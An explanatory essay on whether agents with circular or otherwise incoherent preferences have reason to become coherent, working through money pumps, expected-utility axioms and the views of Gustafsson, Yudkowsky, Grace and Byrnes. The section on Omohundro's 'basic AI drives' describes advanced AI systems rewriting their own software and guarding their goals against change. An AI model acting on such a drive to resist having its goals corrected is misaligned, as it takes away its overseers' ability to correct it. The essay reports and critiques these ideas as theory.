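# Whether agents with incoherent preferences have reason to become coherent

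## What coherent preferences are and how a money pump works

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Its preferences are *coherent* if some rule, called a utility function, can give each outcome a number such that the agent always favours the option with the highest expected number. Otherwise they are *incoherent*. The standard example is a circle of preferences. Suppose a diner likes onion on a pizza better than pineapple, pineapple better than mushroom, and mushroom better than onion. A trader who knows this can lead the diner through swaps of all three toppings, collect a penny along the way, and hand back the kind of slice the diner started with. The trader can do the same again the next day, which raises the question of whether the diner has any reason to stop.

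The usual answer is that agents with incoherent preferences do have reason to become coherent, and some people also predict that any sufficiently capable agent, including an advanced AI system, will do so. But the diner wanted each swap, so it is not obvious why the lost penny should count for more than the three improvements the diner made while losing it.

### Preference, indifference and the four axioms

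In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) defines the basic terms using one relation, X ≽ Y, which means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent *prefers* X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is *indifferent*. If neither holds, the agent has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are *incomplete*.

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent may pick either option. They differ in how the agent responds to a small change in one option. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the orange if the apple has a bite missing. An agent with a gap between the two may still be unable to rank them.

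The options can be risky. A *prospect* attaches a probability to each possible outcome, and XpZ is the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about preferences over prospects. For each axiom, Gustafsson gives an example of someone who breaks it.

- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A person who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and does not regard them as equal either, breaks it.
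- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair, but prefers three lumps to one.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A gambler prefers a certain 1 million dollars to an even chance of 3 million, yet prefers a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of 1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with the same one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides.
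- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z beats Y and some other mixture of them loses to Y. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar.

The diner violates transitivity more crudely than the coffee drinker, since every preference in the diner's circle is strict. Philosophers dispute some of the four axioms more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent has without requiring a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists make the weaker demand that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without violating the requirements that do bind, above all transitivity.

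The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what the axioms amount to when an agent satisfies all of them. Their theorem states that preferences obey the four axioms exactly when there is a function u such that X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that X gives to the outcomes o₁ to oₙ. In a reference entry on the theorem, Demski puts the upshot as choosing whatever does best on average.

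The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes an agent should like. It doesn't fix the size of the utilities either, since doubling them all, or adding a million to each, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. It also doesn't imply that the agent thinks in numbers. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, an observer can describe his purchases as if he put a single price on a life, say 500,000 dollars (leaving aside options too big for the money he has left). Robert may never have thought of such a price, and may find the idea repellent.

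Most importantly here, the theorem does not show that incoherence leads to loss. It implies that an agent that breaks an axiom has no utility function of this kind, but not that this is bad for the agent. Yudkowsky's case for coherence does not rely on the theorem, as a reviewer of his essay on the forum LessWrong points out. Writers on AI use the name "coherence theorems" for results that tie incoherence to avoidable loss, and the reviewer thinks it debatable whether this theorem is one of them. A further argument is needed to show that breaking an axiom leads to a loss, and the best known is the money pump.

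### The pump, trade by trade

In Yudkowsky's version, the diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and has a penny to spare. The trader then makes three offers.

| Offer | The diner gives | The diner gets | Why the diner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mushroom slice and one penny | pineapple slice | prefers pineapple to mushroom by at least a penny |
| 2 | pineapple slice | onion slice | prefers onion to pineapple |
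| 3 | onion slice | mushroom slice | prefers mushroom to onion |

After the third swap the diner has a mushroom slice again and one penny less. No set of scores for the toppings could describe these choices. Onion would have to score above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion, which would put onion above itself.

Yudkowsky calls what the diner did a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here the better strategy was to say no and eat the mushroom slice. Three toppings can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and the diner would have kept the penny with any of these rankings. So the argument does not determine which of the three preferences the diner should give up.

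An agent can follow a dominated strategy even when its preferences form no obvious cycle. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, so she ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. As long as apples are worth anything to her, she has done worse than if she had made no trades, however much she values oranges.

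Gustafsson also assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and would therefore give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to have it. So the diner can't escape by refusing ever to pay, and a trader can charge at every step. In Gustafsson's example, a dean leads a new professor through three contracts that differ in rank and salary and then back to the first, taking a 20-dollar bribe for each change. The professor ends up 60 dollars poorer with the original contract.

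Foresight is a more serious way to escape the pump. Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump fails against an agent who knows the whole sequence of offers beforehand, because such an agent can reason backwards from the end. In the pizza case, the diner would take mushroom at the third offer if they were holding onion. Accepting onion at the second offer therefore means finishing with mushroom, and the diner declines because they like pineapple better. That makes the first offer a choice between pineapple for a penny and mushroom for nothing. The diner pays the penny and keeps the pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom even at that price.

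So Gustafsson has the trader ask for the money first. The diner holds a mushroom slice and knows what is coming:

1. Pay a penny, keep the mushroom slice, and hear no more offers.
2. If the diner refuses that, swap the mushroom slice for onion.
3. If the diner refuses that too, swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.

At the last offer, the diner would take pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom. At the second offer, they would therefore be choosing between onion now and pineapple later, and would take onion. So at the first offer, they are effectively choosing between mushroom less a penny and onion. They prefer mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so they pay. They could have kept both the slice and the penny by refusing all three offers, but they pay because they correctly foresee that they would not keep refusing. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. If the preferences stay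 circular when every option is made a penny better, he can lengthen the sequence until the agent pays more than a million dollars.

Paying at the first offer is sensible, given what the diner would do afterwards. Gustafsson accepts this and faults the diner's circular preferences, which cause those later choices. His reasoning also assumes that only the options still open at each offer should count. An agent that could stick to a plan of refusing every offer would keep its penny, and he spends a chapter arguing against this way of avoiding the money pump.

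A money pump also requires that the agent really has lost something. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has spent money to end up where they began, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. Katja Grace, who writes on the future of AI for the research group AI Impacts, uses this case to explain the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agrees, but denies that this makes every agent coherent. On her account, coherence depends on how behaviour fits with the preferences that produce it. She imagines two couples in two parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to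 the mountains or to the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off sooner or later.

By this standard, a diner who enjoys being led from topping to topping and back to the first is coherent and has spent the penny well, but the diner in the puzzle cares only about the topping and the money. The distinction assumes there are facts about what an agent prefers apart from what it does, and Grace admits that for some creatures it is unclear what those facts would be.

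### From a loss to a reason

The money pump argument for coherence has two steps. First, incoherent preferences expose an agent to losing things it values and getting nothing in return. Second, the agent therefore has reason to change its preferences, or will change them. The table above proves the first step for a diner who takes each offer that looks good, and the dispute is about the second step.

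"The agent ought to be coherent" can be an answer to any of three questions, and evidence that settles one often doesn't settle the others.

Gustafsson's book is almost entirely about whether incoherence is a defect. He holds that if a set of preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation, even for a diner who never meets a trader. He does not claim that non-circular preferences are useful, or that circular ones are likely to harm an agent who has them.

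The question is whether the agent, judging by its current preferences, has a reason to repair the defect. A critic may be right that the diner's circular preferences are irrational and still have no argument that would persuade the diner to change them. Grace's essay on goal-directed behaviour assumes that incoherent creatures do have such a reason, but in a footnote she says it is not clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. She guesses that in practice many do.

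Whether anything will remove an agent's incoherence is a question of prediction, separate from whether the agent has reason to change. An agent can lose its circular preferences, or cease to exist along with them, without ever having had such a reason. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions for an agent to become coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the inconsistency is a logical relation among a great many preferences. The likely losses must be big enough to be worth its attention, and the prospect of loss must move it towards coherence. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

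Three of those conditions are practical. The remaining one is about motive, and it makes the third question depend partly on the second. This is because, as the page mentions, the agent might instead conclude that losing money is good, since it is equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good.

Grace's example of an incoherent agent is Assistant-Bot, a program that buys a gym membership for its user. It signs up at 5 dollars a week, upgrades to 7 dollars to add morning classes, and then accepts a discount of 1 dollar for going only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for a membership no better than the one at 5. Grace identifies three ways such an agent could come under pressure to become coherent. First, the agent could reform itself, because Assistant-Bot prefers the user to have money and this preference counts against a policy that gives money away. Second, a designer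 or user who also likes money can correct the program, and a selection procedure that rewards success can favour versions without the fault. Third, competing agents that waste less do better than Assistant-Bot.

Only the first route requires the agent to have its own reason to become coherent. A firm can go bankrupt through inconsistent pricing without being persuaded of anything. Grace develops the first route and says she expects the other two to work similarly, though she hasn't thought them through. She also doesn't assume that agents will become coherent just because they have an incentive to. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

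There are three main positions on whether the agent itself has a reason to become coherent. The first is that the loss is real, and a diner's desire to keep the penny gives them a reason to fix their circular preferences. The second is that an incoherent agent has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent, because its own preferences already imply that the penny, the pizza and everything else are worth the same. The third is that the agent can keep both its preferences and its money by being careful about which trades it accepts.

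## The view that a sure loss gives the agent reason to repair its preferences

The case for repair starts from Yudkowsky's claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that, however the diner sorts out the three preferences, there must be some better way of choosing. The diner can accept this before deciding which preference to drop, just as someone whose two clocks disagree can know that at least one is wrong without knowing the time.

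The argument depends on the diner preferring more money to less, as Yudkowsky admits in a footnote. To someone who asks why it matters whether the diner or the trader ends up with the penny, he answers that the penny can stand for the time the diner spent moving slices around. Nobody else gained that time, and an effective agent can usually turn time into something else it wants. On this reading, the loss sets back the diner's other goals, whatever the diner thinks about pizza.

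Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, Robert, is a clearer case because he doesn't care about money at all. His options include 100,000 dollars for a dialysis machine that will save 3 lives, 1 million dollars for a liver that will save one child, and 10,000 dollars for hygiene training that will save an expected 100 lives. If he buys the liver and turns down the other two, he saves one life for 1 million dollars when he could have saved an expected 103 for 110,000. Robert wants to save lives, so he has to agree that he chose badly by his own standard.

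Unlike the diner, though, Robert has one overall aim and can check every purchase against it. The diner has three preferences about toppings and one about money, and no further aim that settles which of the four should change. The case for repair is very strong for agents like Robert, but its supporters have to show that agents like the diner are in a similar position.

### Systems that can change themselves

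The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the argument into a prediction about AI. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to approximate rational economic behavior. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Adam Bales gives an academic restatement of the argument, which he traces to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Its conclusion, as he states it, is that we should expect artificial general intelligences to behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

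Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a ten-minute version of the reasoning, which runs as follows.

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. One thing it can do is change its own software. A better algorithm pays off for as long as the system exists, so the system will want to improve itself. A change that accidentally altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so it will first study itself closely and get clear about what its goals are.
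3. Realistic systems have goals that conflict. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game counts.
4. If no utility function fits the way it weighs its goals, others can exploit it. By exploitation Omohundro means losing resources with no compensating benefit, judged by the system's own values.
5. The system therefore has an incentive to find such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

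His example of a weakness is circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, which keep a person driving from city to city, using up time and energy.

Omohundro thinks economic competitors and natural selection also push agents towards rationality, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting a flaw. A system that examines its own structure can consider every possible vulnerability, including ones nobody has found yet. He expects it to remove them all if this "is not too expensive in terms of resources".

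The argument depends heavily on its first step. Omohundro begins with a system that has a goal, and wasted resources count against that goal, so his system resembles Robert more than the diner. The second step is also in some tension with the fifth. Omohundro expects systems to guard their goals against change, and he describes a book-loving agent that a mutation turns into a book burner. But repairing a circle of preferences means giving one up. If the diner stops liking mushroom better than onion, then a future diner who can choose only between those two will take the onion, which the present diner thinks is the worse slice. By the diner's present tastes, the repair is a small version of the book lover's mutation.

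Omohundro observes that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between two or more parts, each of which is rational on its own. Repair would then mean resolving that conflict, which is less alarming than corrupting the system's goals. He doesn't explain in his talk which part should take priority.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh think Omohundro's paper gives good support for the claim that an AI system could develop the drives he describes. They think the stronger claim, that such a system very likely would develop them, needs extra assumptions. They test it against humans, who are intelligent and can improve themselves to some extent. Most people don't often try to become more rational, and some avoid it on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan.

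A commenter on their analysis replies that people have short lives, even shorter productive lives, and steep discount rates, so self-improvement often isn't worth the effort for them. Few AI systems would share these limits. If this is right, the human evidence is a weaker guide to how a system that expects to run for a very long time would behave, and whether a system repairs itself depends partly on how long it has to benefit.

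### Comparing now with three steps ago

Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro says much about how an agent gets from incoherent preferences to better ones. When Grace asked on LessWrong in 2021 why the diner should change their preferences because of the lost penny and ignore the three improvements, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied with an account of how such a change might happen in a human brain.

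Byrnes first limits the argument to preferences about future states of the world, which excludes diners who enjoy the swapping itself or who believe that "yes" is always the proper answer to a waiter's offer. He then notes that nobody can hold a whole future situation in mind. People build plans out of small pieces, such as "I'm impressing my friends" or "this is painful", and like or dislike each piece. Nothing guarantees that these likes and dislikes are consistent, so we should expect circular preferences.

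He gives the example of a prize with three options:

- A: 5 lovely plates
- B: 5 lovely plates and 10 ugly ones
- C: 5 OK plates

Someone choosing between A and B may take B because it contains more items, and the ugly plates can serve as spares or for target practice. The same person may take C over B because its average quality is higher, and A over C for the same reason. They then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Byrnes loosely adapted the example from a discussion in Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has run this exact experiment, so the example is a plausible guess about some people.

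One reader couldn't see why anyone would take C over B, since B includes five plates that are better than anything in C. Byrnes answered that the person may not see B that way. If the 15 plates share a design and come mixed together, and two thirds are cracked and chipped, many people will judge the set as a whole and reject it. Yaakov T, in *All of Yaakov T's Comments + Replies*, then asked whether those people wouldn't also prefer A to B, which would break the circle. Byrnes thought that seeing the same five plates in both A and B might prompt people to split up the larger set, and that fewer would think of this when the alternative is C, which gives no such hint. So the circle depends on people thinking to split B when they compare it with A but not when they compare it with C.

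Now suppose a trader tries to pump this person by charging 25 cents a swap. The person starts with the A plates and 10 dollars, and after three swaps has the A plates and 9.25 dollars. Byrnes thinks the person would soon notice and stop, because they would also compare their position with the one three swaps earlier and see that they have the same plates and less money.

This adds a fourth preference to the three that drove the swaps. Written out with the money included, the person's preferences are:

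(A, $10) ≻ (A, $9.25) ≻ (C, $9.50) ≻ (B, $9.75) ≻ (A, $10)

The comparison with the start is the first link in this chain, and the three swaps are the others. The chain is still a circle, with four links where the plates alone had three. The circle itself gives no reason to trust the first link over the others. A person could just as well judge any of the swaps a clear improvement and conclude that losing 75 cents must be fine. If the comparison with the start should count for more than the swaps, something besides the circle has to explain why.

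Byrnes's account of how circular preferences arise suggests an explanation. The ranking of the plates changes because each pairing draws attention to a different feature, quantity in one case and average quality in another. The A plates with 10 dollars and the A plates with 9.25 dollars differ only in the money. However the trader frames the choice, the person will prefer the larger sum, even after thinking it over. The preference for C over B looks much shakier, since it may disappear once the person realises that they could keep the five good plates and throw the rest away. So the person has a decent reason to trust the comparison with the start, but that reason depends on the other preferences being shaky. If the diner has considered all three toppings carefully and still likes each one better than the next, the explanation gives them no special reason to trust their preference for keeping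 the penny.

To make the comparison, the agent must also remember its earlier positions and at some point consult that memory. An agent that only compares what it holds with the next offer will keep trading around the cycle.

Even when the agent stops swapping, it may not have repaired its preferences. The person in Byrnes's example has learned to refuse a fourth swap, but might still choose B over A the next day if nobody mentioned C. Byrnes thinks the learning goes further than this. People can have a preference for reducing the contradictions among their other preferences, because he thinks doing so is roughly "Pareto-improving", meaning that it serves some preferences better and none worse. Each time someone notices that they are working at cross-purposes and prevents it, they benefit, so the habit gets reinforced. He compares this to a market that becomes more consistent as traders look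 for arbitrage, the chance to profit from two prices that don't agree.

That claim is only roughly true. Stopping on the spot is a Pareto improvement over going round again, since the person keeps the same plates and more money. Changing the underlying preferences need not be one, though it may be in the plates case. The person wants a pretty collection and also wants extra plates, and option B satisfies both wishes once they think of splitting it. Their preferences were circular because they had overlooked this, and they lose nothing by noticing it.

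The diner has overlooked nothing, so any repair gives something up. Suppose the diner settles on the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom. This keeps two of the old preferences and reverses the third. If the diner only ever visits restaurants that serve just onion and mushroom, no trader can run the money pump there, and the repaired diner will always eat onion when the old diner would have eaten mushroom and liked it better. But the repair also stops the diner from losing money through a circle of trades, which may well be worth reversing one preference.

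### Keeping the circle and dropping the dislike of paying

A critic can grant all this and still say the money pump shows only that the diner has to give something up. The diner's circular tastes conflict with their dislike of paying for nothing. Yudkowsky and Omohundro assume that the diner will break the circle, but a diner who can edit their own preferences could keep the circle and drop the dislike of paying for nothing. They would then keep handing over pennies without regret, treating the payments as an expense.

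The prospect of running out of money gives this diner a reason to choose one edit over the other only if they already mind running out. They probably would run out soon, and that might help us predict which agents will be around later.

The better reply is that the diner does mind losing money, because it is useful for so much else they want. The circular preferences matter only when the diner is choosing among three toppings, but they need money for rent, the train home, tomorrow's lunch and most other plans they will ever make. Omohundro makes the same point about AI systems, arguing that more space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost all goals. Byrnes calls the wish for more money a "default" preference on these grounds. If the diner has to give up either the circular preferences or the wish for money, dropping the wish for money would disrupt far more of their life than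 deciding that onion is better than mushroom.

The diner may not be able to give up only the wish for money. As long as they want to pay the rent and can see that rent takes money, they will come to want money again. To stop for good, they would have to stop wanting the rent paid, along with the train and the lunch, or stop noticing what these things cost.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that the diner's other plans are mostly in order, so the money has a definite use. If the inconsistency about pizza has already spread to how the diner values rent and lunch, counting the plans that involve money doesn't help. The reply also assumes that the diner would rather make a small change to their preferences than a large one. Most people would, since they like most of their preferences as they are, but this is a further preference that an agent could lack.

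The critic can also suggest a smaller change, in which the diner keeps caring about money everywhere except in topping swaps and treats the pennies lost there as the price of a pastime. The diner can still pay the rent as long as the losses stay small. Counting the plans that a change would disrupt doesn't rule this one out, because it disrupts hardly any, so the defender of repair has to argue about how much money the diner would lose.

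Many people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. Yudkowsky imagines offering someone with these preferences a switch with two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90 per cent gamble. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing (heads) or whatever the switch is set to (tails). Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million and B to a 45 per cent chance of 5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain million and a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

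Such a person might say that they value the feeling of certainty, so they got something for the two pennies they paid. Yudkowsky accepts that this may just be a fact about what they value, but asks them to weigh a minute of that feeling against what another 4 million dollars could do for them. He thinks a person could well care more about how a decision feels than about its result when buying something like a stuffed animal, but he doubts this when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

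By that standard, a diner could reasonably keep cyclic preferences that cost a few pennies, but not if faced with Gustafsson's million-dollar version of the money pump. But to apply the standard, the diner must say how much keeping the preferences is worth. People who enjoy certainty can at least try to put a price on that feeling. The diner's preferences provide no such price, because each topping is worth at least a penny more to the diner than the next, all the way around the cycle.

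### When repair costs more than it saves

Even if the diner cares about the penny and is willing to change their circular preferences, doing so may not be worth the effort. AI Impacts lists four conditions for self-repair, from detecting the flaw to being able to change it. These are easy to meet with three pizza toppings but much harder with a normal number of options.

Incoherence can be hard to detect. Among 100 options there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the agent's preferences within any of those groups of three might be circular. Preferences over gambles add many more possible inconsistencies to check. Yudkowsky himself says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

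The expected loss is also often small, because a trader has to do the same search. In the LessWrong discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one participant suggests that finding a loop in someone's preferences takes computation, and that the victim may notice after a few rounds. The trader then has to recover the cost of the search from a few small gains. Armstrong and colleagues likewise observe that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick.

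Someone can also lose repeatedly without changing. Another participant in the discussion knew of a man who would buy a new games console, find that he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console for much less than he had paid, and do much the same a few months later. Others put this down to bad budgeting or extreme impatience, so it may not be a case of circular preferences, but it does suggest that a visible and repeated loss isn't always enough to reform a person. Wanting to reform isn't always enough either. A further participant remarked that many addicts would gladly get rid of the unwanted motivation if they knew how.

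An agent could also get the repair wrong. Armstrong and colleagues argue that an agent without a utility function might reasonably fear acquiring one. Agents that maximise expected utility tend to sacrifice everything their utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that understands itself poorly could leave out something it valued and never get it back. They add that a group might hold together better if its members all agree to forgo some rationality, in which case a member who repairs its own preferences loses out.

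A simple sum puts these costs together. Let an agent meet a trader who has found its loop m times a year, go round r times before it stops, and lose f dollars each round, for T years. Let C be the cost of finding and fixing the flaw, q the chance of botching the repair, and D the damage if that happens. Leaving aside any discount for later losses, repair pays when

m × r × f × T > C + q × D

The table applies this to the diner and to a program that makes purchases for a large company, using invented numbers.

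| | Diner | Purchasing program |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with such a trader each year (m) | 2 | 10,000 |
| Rounds before stopping (r) | 3 | 3 |
| Loss per round (f) | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Loss over ten years | 60 cents | 3,000 dollars |
| Finding and fixing the flaw (C) | 10 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Risk of a botched repair (q × D) | 1% of 50 dollars | 1% of 50,000 dollars |
| Net result of repair | lose 9.90 dollars | gain 2,000 dollars |

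The diner would spend 10.50 dollars to save 60 cents, so he or she should leave the circle alone. The program's flaw is no worse than the diner's, but the program should repair itself because it meets traders much more often. If the chance of a botched repair were 6 per cent instead of the original 1 per cent, however, the expected damage would rise to 3,000 dollars and the program would lose 500 dollars by reforming. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent but the program learned to stop after one round, the loss it could avoid would fall to 1,000 dollars, exactly the cost of the repair.

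Omohundro's condition that repair not take too many resources allows for all of this. His prediction is therefore most plausible when a system acts very often, lasts a long time and understands itself well, and when its flaws cause it large losses.

However, every entry in the sum is in dollars, so the sum presupposes the condition about motive. An agent that works it out has already accepted that a lost dollar is a loss. Armstrong and colleagues say that an expected utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but that an agent that is not yet rational has no reason to agree. A diner who considers the penny a fair price for three improvements will put the loss at zero, so no repair that costs anything will seem worth making.

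## The view that an incoherent agent has no more reason to become coherent than less

Grace objects that the diner may be right to put the loss at zero. Losing money for nothing is bad for an agent with a coherent utility function that gives money some weight, but the diner has no such function. They lost the penny only by making trades they judged good. Losing a penny amounts to losing some pizza the diner would like, but it also amounts to three swaps that each brought a better slice. Grace asks why the diner should reform because of the lost pizza and ignore the improvements.

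Money pumps belong to a family of arguments in which, according to *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), attitudes are judged by their consequences. In these arguments, a set of preferences is irrational if it leads to choices with some undesirable feature. But this gives the diner a reason to become coherent only if the diner, and not just a critic such as Gustafsson, finds the feature undesirable. The diner can judge this only by the preferences that the argument has put in doubt.

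One way to meet this demand is to show that the agent loses something it plainly wants. In an example from AI Impacts, an agent has circular preferences among three kinds of fruit but prefers any fruit to none. If money buys fruit, an agent that pays to trade around the circle gives up fruit it could have bought and gets nothing in return.

Grace can accept that the agent cares about fruit and now has less of it. But the agent got there by making three comparisons, and it preferred the move each time. She then argues that the problem may go much deeper, because a single inconsistency can leave an agent with no settled view of what anything is worth.

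### Two prices for an apple

In her example, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, however many apples and dollars it already has. On a graph with apples on one axis and dollars on the other, its indifference curves, which join combinations it regards as equally good, are parallel straight lines. The agent accepts only trades that keep it on the same line or move it to a better one.

Suppose the same agent is also indifferent between an apple and $2. These preferences are incoherent only if both prices apply to the same apple in the same circumstances. As Grace points out elsewhere, a creature that values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't incoherent, since it may care what day it is.

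Write each exchange as a pair of numbers, the change in apples and then the change in dollars. Selling an apple at the low price is (−1, +1), and selling one at the high price is (−1, +2). An indifferent agent will also make either exchange backwards. If it sells s apples at $1 and t apples at $2, counting a purchase as a negative sale, its holdings change by

s(−1, +1) + t(−1, +2) = (−s − t, s + 2t)

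Suppose a trader wants to bring about some particular change (x, y). Setting −s − t = x and s + 2t = y, and solving, gives

s = −2x − y and t = x + y

There is a solution for any x and y, so the agent can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other through trades it doesn't object to. If x and y are whole numbers, then s and t are too, so no trade requires a fraction of an apple.

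If the agent turns four apples into two with no change in money, x is −2 and y is 0, so s is 4 and t is −2. The agent sells four apples at $1 each and spends the $4 on two apples at $2 each. It is indifferent at every step and finishes with half its apples. The table gives some other things that four apples are worth to this agent, assuming it can go into debt along the way.

| Four apples are worth as much as | Trades at $1 an apple | Trades at $2 an apple |
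|---|---|---|
| two apples and $2 | sell 2 | none |
| two apples | sell 4 | buy 2 |
| one apple and $2 | sell 4 | buy 1 |
| a debt of $1 | sell 9 | buy 5 |
| $1,000,000 | buy 999,992 | sell 999,996 |

If an agent trades apples only at $1 each, the sum of its dollars and its apples never changes. If it trades only at $2, the sum of its dollars and twice its apples never changes. If it trades at both prices, no such sum stays constant, because the agent can lose a dollar by selling an apple for $1 and buying it back for $2, or gain a dollar by buying at $1 and selling at $2.

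The inconsistency then spreads to other goods through their prices. Suppose the agent consistently values a loaf of bread at $2. Since $2 is worth one apple at the high price and two at the low price, the loaf is worth one apple and also two apples. It is also worth nothing, because the agent can sell the loaf for $2 and then lose the $2 by twice selling an apple for $1 and buying it back for $2. The same reasoning applies to anything else the agent would trade for money at a steady price.

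With more goods, Grace's lines become planes in a space of many dimensions. An agent with consistent prices stays on a flat surface of combinations with equal total value, which has one dimension fewer than the whole space. If the agent also accepts a single exchange that leads off the surface, it can reach any combination. Grace concludes that an agent with just this one flaw would be effectively indifferent between all outcomes, though she adds that some creatures might be able to confine their incoherence to a restricted region, a possibility she hadn't thought through.

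### Round the circle and back

The apple trader is indifferent at each step, whereas the diner strictly prefers each new slice to the last. A circle of strict preferences has much the same effect. Suppose the diner has a mushroom slice and $10, and pays a penny each time they trade all the way round the toppings and back to mushroom. After a hundred rounds, they have a mushroom slice and $9. If they would still pay the penny when poorer, they can carry on until the money runs out.

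The diner also likes money, so they will accept a gift of a dollar and go back up to $10, or on to $1,000,000 if the gifts continue. A series of trades that the diner accepts can therefore take them from any level of wealth to any other, and leave them with whichever topping the trader chooses.

This is stranger than the apple case because every step is an improvement. One chain of improvements leads from $10 to $9, and another leads from $9 to $10. If a chain of improvements always made the last thing better than the first, each sum would be better than the other. The diner has never been indifferent between the two sums and takes the $10 when offered a direct choice, so calling them equal, though a natural way to resolve this, would misdescribe the diner's preferences.

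Inferring a value from the chain also assumes transitivity, the axiom that the diner violates. Grace is wary of this inference herself. In a footnote, she suggests thinking of an incoherent creature as having "decision criteria", such as choosing X over Y and Y over Z, which needn't imply anything about how it would choose between X and Z. The derivations prove that trades can lead such a creature to any outcome, but it doesn't follow that the creature implicitly values all outcomes equally.

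*A simple toy coherence theorem* offers some formal support for this further claim. It considers a world where the present state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the final state has value. If every final state has the same value, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only under this assignment of values, namely those whose choices imply inconsistent preferences linking all the final states to one another.

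So we can describe such an agent as doing the best it can by its own values only if we assume that it values everything equally. An agent with those values would have no reason to repair its preferences, or to do anything else. The description is a poor explanation of the diner's three swaps, because it would have fitted any other behavior equally well.

### The rule of explosion in logic

Grace compares having incoherent preferences to having inconsistent beliefs. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called explosion. Suppose someone accepts both that the shop is open (P) and that it is not open (not-P). From these, they can prove any other statement Q, such as that the moon is a loaf of bread, in four lines.

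1. P, which the person accepts.
2. P or Q, which follows from line 1 because an "or" statement is true if either part is.
3. Not-P, which the person also accepts.
4. Q, which follows from lines 2 and 3, because at least one of P and Q is true and it isn't P.

Replacing Q with not-Q in the same four lines proves that the moon is not a loaf of bread. In the apple case, the second price corresponds to not-P, and swapping things of equal worth corresponds to the rules of inference. Grace suggests that once an agent makes one incoherent evaluation, every other evaluation follows, so the agent can equally conclude that becoming more coherent would be better or that becoming less coherent would be.

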